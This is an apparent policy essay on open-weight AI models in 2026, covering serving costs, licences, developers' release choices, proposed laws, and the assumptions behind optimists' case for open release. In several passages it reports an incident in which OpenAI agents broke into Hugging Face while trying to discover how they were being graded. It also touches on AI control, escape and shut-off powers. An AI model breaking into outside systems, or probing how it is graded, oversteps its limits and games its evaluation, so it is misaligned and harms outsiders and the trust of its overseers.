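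The best open models are bigger still. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up of at least 64 chips for serving it to users. Mozilla's report says that Kimi K3 is open but that most people who have it can't run it.

The four-month lag therefore applies to people with access to a data centre. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. Someone with a single chip would thus lag by several times the four-month figure.

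Most people will rent access to open models instead of running them on their own hardware. Any company with servers can download a model and offer it to customers, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Renters give up some of the independence that makes open weights attractive, because the host can read what they write or close their accounts. But they can move to another host and keep using the same model, which they can't do with a closed model from a single company.

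Some licences restrict this competition. Anyone who wants to offer Mistral Large 4 as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. A business with revenue above $20 million a year needs an agreement with Meta before it sells access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot has a similar condition for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These conditions apply to the large cloud companies best placed to undercut a developer. DeepSeek's licences, by contrast, let anyone host its models.

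### One copy or thousands

Running an open model is already cheap for occasional use. AISI compared the cost of its long network attacks using the developers' advertised prices. Each run processed up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far. Prices also keep falling. Moonshot charges a third less for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for the weaker Kimi K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

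At that price, ten thousand runs of GLM-5.2 would cost $460,000, which a large company could easily afford but most people couldn't. Suppose a company owns 800,000 chips, a citizen rents eight, and both use the same open AGI. The company then has 100,000 times as much computing power. If the price of computing halves, both can do twice as much for the same money, so the company's relative advantage stays the same.

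Extra computing power can also make each copy of a model perform better. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5.5 at different effort levels, which control how long it works on a problem. Its score rose by 23 points from the lowest level to the highest, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Claude is closed, but open models that can think for longer probably benefit in the same way. Two people running the same open model may therefore get quite different performance if one can spend ten times as much on each question.

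An AI that checks a contract or spots a scam needs very little computing power, but citizens would have to pool a lot of money or hardware to match a state that can run millions of copies. This weakens the argument that open weights would protect citizens from a powerful state.

High costs are also poor protection against misuse, because some kinds of harm need only one success. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal can afford that without owning any data-centre chips. Computing costs would therefore still keep an ordinary person from competing with a government long after they had stopped being an obstacle to certain crimes.

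The same low prices help defenders. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article found this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

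### Why developers publish their models

All of this depends on someone continuing to publish strong models, and no developer has to. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed when it launched in April 2026. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, and on October 15, a little over six months after the closed launch, it published the open version of Muse Spark. Meta said it had given the open version extra safety training and checked it against its own release criteria. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that advanced AI should not be concentrated in a few companies.

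Mistral offered Mistral Large 4 through its own service on October 6 and published the weights three weeks later, on October 29. In between, it planned to let government authorities and security experts test a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. Mistral says the published model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests for help with cyber-attacks, but admits that the model could make real attacks easier.

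Moonshot waited less than two weeks to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro. As a different precaution, it left data on cyber-security out of the training. This should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user has to teach the model what it is missing. But the published model kept most of the ability, solving 81% of the problems in one of Moonshot's own hacking tests, compared with 90.5% for a version without this restriction.

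Developers don't earn much directly from models they give away. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects programmers to hundreds of models. Yet closed developers collected 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. The periods differ, but the figures suggest that a developer can attract most of the users and still struggle to pay for the next model. Setting conditions on hosting is one way to recover some of that money.

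Governments may have reasons to pay instead. The two committee chairmen argued that Beijing uses state support, low prices and wide distribution to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. If the chairmen are right, Chinese releases may continue even at a loss, but only while they serve Beijing's interests. The leading open models in Artificial Analysis's October ranking were all Chinese. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are subject to Chinese law, so a change of policy could stop most of the strongest open releases at once.

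The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants American developers to fill the gap. It says their open releases are voluntary and irregular, partly because they fear distillation. The developers want antitrust protection so that they can work together on security. The institute proposes giving it to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. This would make the supply more reliable, but the institute admits that few models may be able to compete with Chinese ones while also being safe to publish and posing no threat to the developer's trade secrets.

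A company would find it much harder to give away an AGI than a chatbot. It might earn far more by keeping the AGI private, and the safety tests that Meta and Mistral describe would be more likely to reveal something alarming. The record of 2026 is good evidence that companies will publish models a few months behind the frontier, but weak evidence that any of them would publish an AGI.

### Laws and bills

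No American law against releasing open weights appears to have been in force at the start of December 2026. Several bills would have given the government power over the most capable models, whether open or closed.

The strictest proposal, described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill, which was still in committee, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily halt the development of some other advanced models. Companies would need the government's permission to develop or distribute models above a certain level, and some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A new department could order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet. The company couldn't do that to copies on other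 people's computers, so the department would have a strong reason to refuse permission for an open AGI.

Other proposals target individual models. In July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also override state AI laws and impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. That duty is milder than making developers liable for everything users do. But a court might ask whether a developer can take reasonable care with a model it can no longer monitor or withdraw, and fear of such a case could discourage open releases even without a ban.

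Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, relaying reports from Reuters and Politico, describes a bill that would give the government a much narrower power. It could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, a cyber-attack or a model evading its developer's controls, and officials would also have to persuade a judge.

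These limits resemble the narrow grounds for refusal that Pope wanted in 2023, but they suit closed models better than open ones. A judge can order a company to switch off its servers once a danger becomes imminent, but by then an open model may be on thousands of computers. To stop an open release in time, officials would have to show that the danger was imminent before anyone outside the company had used the model.

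Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). The two committee chairmen wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Under such a ban, private citizens could still download them. The White House's voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones.

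The European Union already regulates general-purpose models, with lighter duties for those released under a free licence. Models that pose a "systemic risk" don't qualify for the lighter duties, and a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its developer used a very large amount of computing power to train it. It is unclear from Mistral's documents whether Mistral Large 4 falls into this category. An AGI very probably would, so its developer could still publish the weights in Europe but would have to meet the stricter duties.

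American policy may change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new majority seemed eager to investigate AI companies but had not settled on an AI policy. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Members of both parties were also pressing for stricter controls on exports of AI chips to China. Those controls could slow open models more than a law about weights would, because the developers of the best open models need chips to train new ones.

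## Which of these beliefs depend on which

Someone who wants anyone to be free to run an AGI, and who expects life to be good afterwards, has to hold several beliefs at once. No member of Belrose and Pope's group seems to have set them out as a single argument. Five matter most, and a different conclusion fails with each:

1. People will be able to control AGI. If this is false, Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate of extinction fails, and so does most of the case for building an AGI at all, open or closed.
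2. Society can cope with the AIs that people misuse or that escape. If it can't, an AGI's weights are too dangerous to publish, though a well-guarded company might still run one.
3. Concentrated power is a greater danger than misuse. If it isn't, the political reason for accepting the risks of open release fails, although open models would still be useful for research.
4. Open release disperses power. If it doesn't, people who fear a monopoly on AI need another remedy, such as public ownership of shares or computing power.
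5. People will keep an income or some other claim on what AI produces. If they don't, most of them could be poor in a world where everyone has a copy of an AGI.

Some of these beliefs make others harder to hold, and the belief in easy control does this more than any other.

### What easy control supports

Pope's fear of concentrated power rests partly on his belief that AI will be easy to control, since a dictator can't rely on an AI that nobody controls. Without that belief, only his example of mass surveillance would still support the fear.

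The belief that AI is easy to control gives much less support to the belief that society can cope with misuse. Easy control should make accidental escapes rarer, but it wouldn't stop terrorists from using obedient AIs or, as Byrnes pointed out, stop anyone from building a power-seeking AI on purpose. Facts about gradient descent can't settle whether a city would get through an attack with a new pathogen, because that depends on air filters, tests and hospitals.

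The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them in a test. In Noahpinion's *Roundup #87*, the economics writer Noah Smith used the incident to distinguish two meanings of alignment, obedience and benevolence. The agents had orders to be relentless, and they put far more effort into the task than anyone wanted. Smith concluded that alignment in the fullest sense is impossible, because doing what people ask will always conflict with doing what is good for them. That seems too strong, since a good employee manages both most of the time. But he was right that an AI can pursue its assigned task faithfully and still harm outsiders. OpenAI can retrain its agents to respect outsiders, but if their weights were public, anyone could undo that training.

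If AI is easy to control, it is also harder to believe that people will keep their incomes by working. Smith argued that an AI has to act on its own for long periods before it can make people economically obsolete. Narayanan, who views AI as "normal technology", gave some evidence about this in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). His team at Princeton tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A business can hand over work to the first agent but needs someone to supervise the second.

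People keep some jobs today because AI is unreliable. If Belrose and Pope are right that AI is easy to control, and if their kind of control also makes AI reliable at work, employers will lose that reason to keep people. An optimist about control should therefore worry more about wages than someone who expects AI to remain unreliable. Barnett accepts something like this combination of optimism about control and pessimism about wages, since he expects wages to collapse but hopes other income will more than make up for the loss.

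### How much power a release would disperse

The beliefs about misuse, concentrated power and open release come together in a rough sum, which leaves out ordinary benefits such as research and cheap services:

net benefit of release = (harm from concentrated power × share of that harm the release prevents) − extra harm from misuse and escape

A person can agree with Pope that concentrated power is a greater danger than misuse and escape, and still oppose publishing an AGI's weights, because publishing them might prevent too little of the harm from concentrated power. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the expected harm from concentrated power is 10 units and that publishing the weights would add 2 units of harm from misuse and escape. If publishing prevents only a tenth of the harm from concentrated power, it prevents 1 unit and adds 2. It would have to prevent more than a fifth of that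 harm to be worthwhile. The same reasoning applies with other numbers, though the threshold changes.

Economies of scale, which Pope himself stressed, reduce the share of abuse that private copies of an AI can prevent, by an amount that depends on the kind of abuse. A private copy protects its owner from a company that cuts off its customers, but it would probably do little against a government with millions of AI officials and soldiers.

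The delay between closed and open models affects both how much open models protect people and how much harm they do. An open model that is several months old gives citizens less protection against the owners of the newest closed model. It also does less harm, if defenders have used those months to prepare.

Even if open release dispersed power perfectly, it would not give anyone an income, because the owners of the hardware would still collect most of the earnings. Open models could help indirectly by protecting the democracy that lets voters tax those owners, but only if open release does disperse power. Someone who thinks economies of scale would keep power concentrated anyway would need another way to secure people's incomes, such as giving them shares before the owners become too powerful.

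People need an income or an allowance of computing power to run a free model on a useful scale. A claim on what AI produces may therefore do more to make open models politically useful than open models do to help people get such a claim.

### Gradual progress as a reason for optimism

The case for optimism depends on how fast AI improves, and optimists relied on gradual progress well before Belrose and Pope chose the name "AI Optimists". Around 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that people would develop advanced AI safely: Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Ernest Davis and Robin Hanson. All five seemed to expect AI to advance without a sudden jump. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they came up, and Christiano and Gleave gave the same reason.

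Many of the optimists' arguments were not especially technical. Some interviewees thought that researchers who found a system was broken would stop and correct it instead of patching over the fault and redeploying it. Another argument was that many technical problems seem as hopeless as AI safety did then and still get solved within about ten years. The interviewers had the impression that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed on both counts, because they expected human-level AI to arrive quickly, perhaps suddenly, and expected a strong temptation to patch and redeploy. One interviewer remarked that economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to judge such claims.

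These people were optimists only by comparison, as Shah's 90% estimate shows. But Belrose's argument against a pause is much like theirs, because it also relies on gradual progress to give developers time to correct problems.

However, developers can't correct the copies of an open model that other people run. Gradual progress is therefore a good reason to expect developers to improve their next model, but a weaker reason to let everyone keep a faulty one. It supports open release when a model's faults are tolerable, or when the developer has first observed a closed version for some time. Meta came close to doing the latter when it waited six months between the closed and open releases of Muse Spark, though it may have had other reasons for waiting.

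A sudden jump in AI capability would make both closed and open AGI more dangerous. The leader would gain a huge advantage over everyone else if it kept its AGI closed, which is what Belrose feared, and criminals would get a published AGI before anyone had built defences. Expecting a jump therefore doesn't settle whether open release is wise, though a jump would make the wrong choice much more harmful.

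Christiano and Shah said that evidence about how institutions handle safety problems could change their minds. Some of the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. Dario Amodei called that September to "pace the frontier" because he was concerned that safety work was falling behind AI's abilities. The interviewees had hoped gradual progress would prevent such a gap.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor are optimistic for quite different reasons. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay "AI as Normal Technology". "Normal" is a confusing word here, since they count electricity and the internet as normal. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, with people and institutions in control.

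They distinguish improvements in AI from their effects on society. Before a new ability affects society, somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to start using the product, and organizations have to rearrange themselves around it. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced steam engines with electric power. Redesigning factories around production lines and changing how workers were trained and managed took nearly 40 years. AI may already be following the same course. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

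Dangerous mistakes slow adoption further. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and the regulation that follows them, to keep adoption slow wherever errors can do serious harm.

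Belrose and Pope rely on training to make a model safe. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on defenses outside the model, such as email filters, secure software and checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials. They do so because whether a use is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email, for example, could be advertising or part of a fraud. To keep control of AI itself, they recommend audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system no more access than it needs. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, including both Belrose and Pope's 1% and higher estimates from pessimists, because there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate them.

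Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are right, most of the danger in Pope's manipulation example would disappear. Their prediction is hard to test, because researchers can't ethically persuade people to ruin themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept persuading people to make small charitable donations as a substitute. But they take surveillance and the concentration of power seriously, and think that such risks matter more than an AI takeover if AI is normal technology.

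This leads them to prefer resilience (society's ability to absorb harm and recover) over "nonproliferation" (limiting who can have powerful AI). Many organizations already know how to build capable models, so they expect powerful AI to spread despite restrictions. A society that had relied on restrictions would then have few other defences. Restrictions would also concentrate the market in fewer companies, and a flaw in a single widely used model could affect every product built on it.

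Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their advice could backfire if AI isn't a normal technology. Transparency rules, early-warning systems and whistleblower protection help either way. Open models help if AI is normal, but "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if it isn't. The two recommend promoting open releases cautiously and being ready to change course. This is reasonable advice for most policies, but it is difficult to follow with open weights. A government can't recall weights that have already been released, so it would have to change course before a dangerous model came out.

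Their support for open models also doesn't mean they support publishing an AGI. They described a world where AI is far more advanced than in 2025 and more and more human work consists of specifying what AI should do and checking it. They said they didn't know what would come after that.

### What they narrowed in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but not the one about safety. He wrote that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He thought AI's ability to surprise even its developers justified extraordinary government action, including keeping dangerous products off the market.

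Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They explained that slow adoption supports only their claims about jobs. An attacker doesn't have to redesign a factory or get past a regulator, so misuse can come quickly even if economic change is slow. How much harm misuse does depends on the offence-defence balance and on how well society has prepared.

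This makes their case for openness clearer but also easier to attack, because they admitted that governments had done little to prepare. They expected schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and did not think the transition would be smooth by default. They replied that restrictions could gain only a few months, because open models were only months behind the best closed ones. They accepted that a short delay might help defenders, but thought governments should use it to build defences rather than try to keep extending it.

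Their best historical example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. The example is encouraging for cyber-security but less so for pathogens, because finding a weakness in the human body doesn't provide a quick way to repair it. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on making materials and equipment harder to obtain, and on the practical skill that an attack requires.

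In his July talk, Narayanan added that the whole framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In 2025 he and Kapoor had argued that economic change would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. He still expected it to be slow whatever a company might achieve in its laboratory. Medical trials would still take years, and AI would improve fastest at tasks with answers a computer can check. But the condition matters for open AGI, because people who expect such a discontinuity can agree with everything he says about electricity and still reject his conclusion.

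The break-in at Hugging Face tested other parts of the 2025 essay. That September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) looked for a middle ground between the cyber-security and AI safety communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Many people in AI safety considered such incidents a crisis for alignment. The essay had predicted that an AI that took its orders too literally would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with important ones. The agents did fail in a test, which fits that prediction. But the test harmed an outside company, whereas the essay had placed most of the risk in the use of AI rather than its development.

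### Obedient AI soon, or slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor favor wide access, as Pope does, but they start from almost opposite expectations about AI. Pope expects AI to become capable and loyal enough to replace the people on whom rulers depend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be most useful when people steer it, and they hope to stop it from acquiring much power of its own. In his July talk, Narayanan said a future in which AIs own and run companies would be dystopian even if the AIs were aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democracy. Barnett looks forward to a fully automated economy, which would come close to that future.

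Slow adoption may reassure workers about the next ten years, and loyal AGI may make citizens enormously wealthy, but these are different forecasts, and optimists can't safely count on both. If change is slow, the tenfold growth that would pay for Barnett's pensions will be slow too. If AGI soon does nearly all intellectual work, history's 40-year transitions are a poor guide to how long people will keep their jobs. Misuse and surveillance are partial exceptions, because both could spread quickly even if most offices change slowly.

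Some critics accept one half of the case and reject the other. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thought Narayanan and Kapoor were probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market would be unrecognizable by 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that AI able to automate large parts of people's jobs would be far from "normal". This is a fair objection to the name, but it weakens the argument less, since Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that the changes would be small.

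The table compares six positions. A dash leaves a question open and doesn't mean that the person has never answered it.

| | How capable, and how soon | How controllable | How open | Economic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose | AI might take her own job within two years (probably early 2025) | Easy to control; about a 1% chance of extinction (2023) | Supports open-source AI (2024) | No detailed account known |
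| Pope | Money will buy "extremely loyal intelligence" (2023) | Easier to control than people; chance of doom below 1% (2024) | Wants wide public access; his 2023 essay doesn't discuss open weights | Wealth may bring more power, though low running costs limit this (2023) |
| Barnett | AI eventually automates all work; a one in three chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years | — | — | Wages probably collapse, but most people become much richer (2025) |
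| Buterin | Takes superhuman AI seriously and wants it to come later (2025) | Possibly very dangerous, but society can build defences (2025) | Favours openness, but not faster frontier AI merely because it is open (2025) | — |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative over decades, barring a discontinuity (2025–26) | Controllable through institutions and technical limits, with little reliance on alignment (2025) | Cautiously favour open releases (2025) | Work shifts towards directing and checking AI; governments should redistribute gains (2025) |
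| Byrnes | The most powerful AI may keep learning, as a brain does (2023) | Takeover likely even if a technical method of control is easy (2023) | Did not aim his argument at open models | Businesses will want AIs that can learn any job (2023) |

Belrose, Buterin, and Narayanan and Kapoor all favour openness, but different discoveries would change the case for each. Proof that training produces AIs that secretly disobey would damage Belrose's position most. Buterin already allows for hostile AI, so he would have more trouble with evidence that air filters, sensors and secure software can't keep up with attackers. If companies began to run for months with hardly any staff, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their forecast about jobs. Their advice to protect hospitals and power grids would then be more urgent, and they would need a new argument for publishing models.
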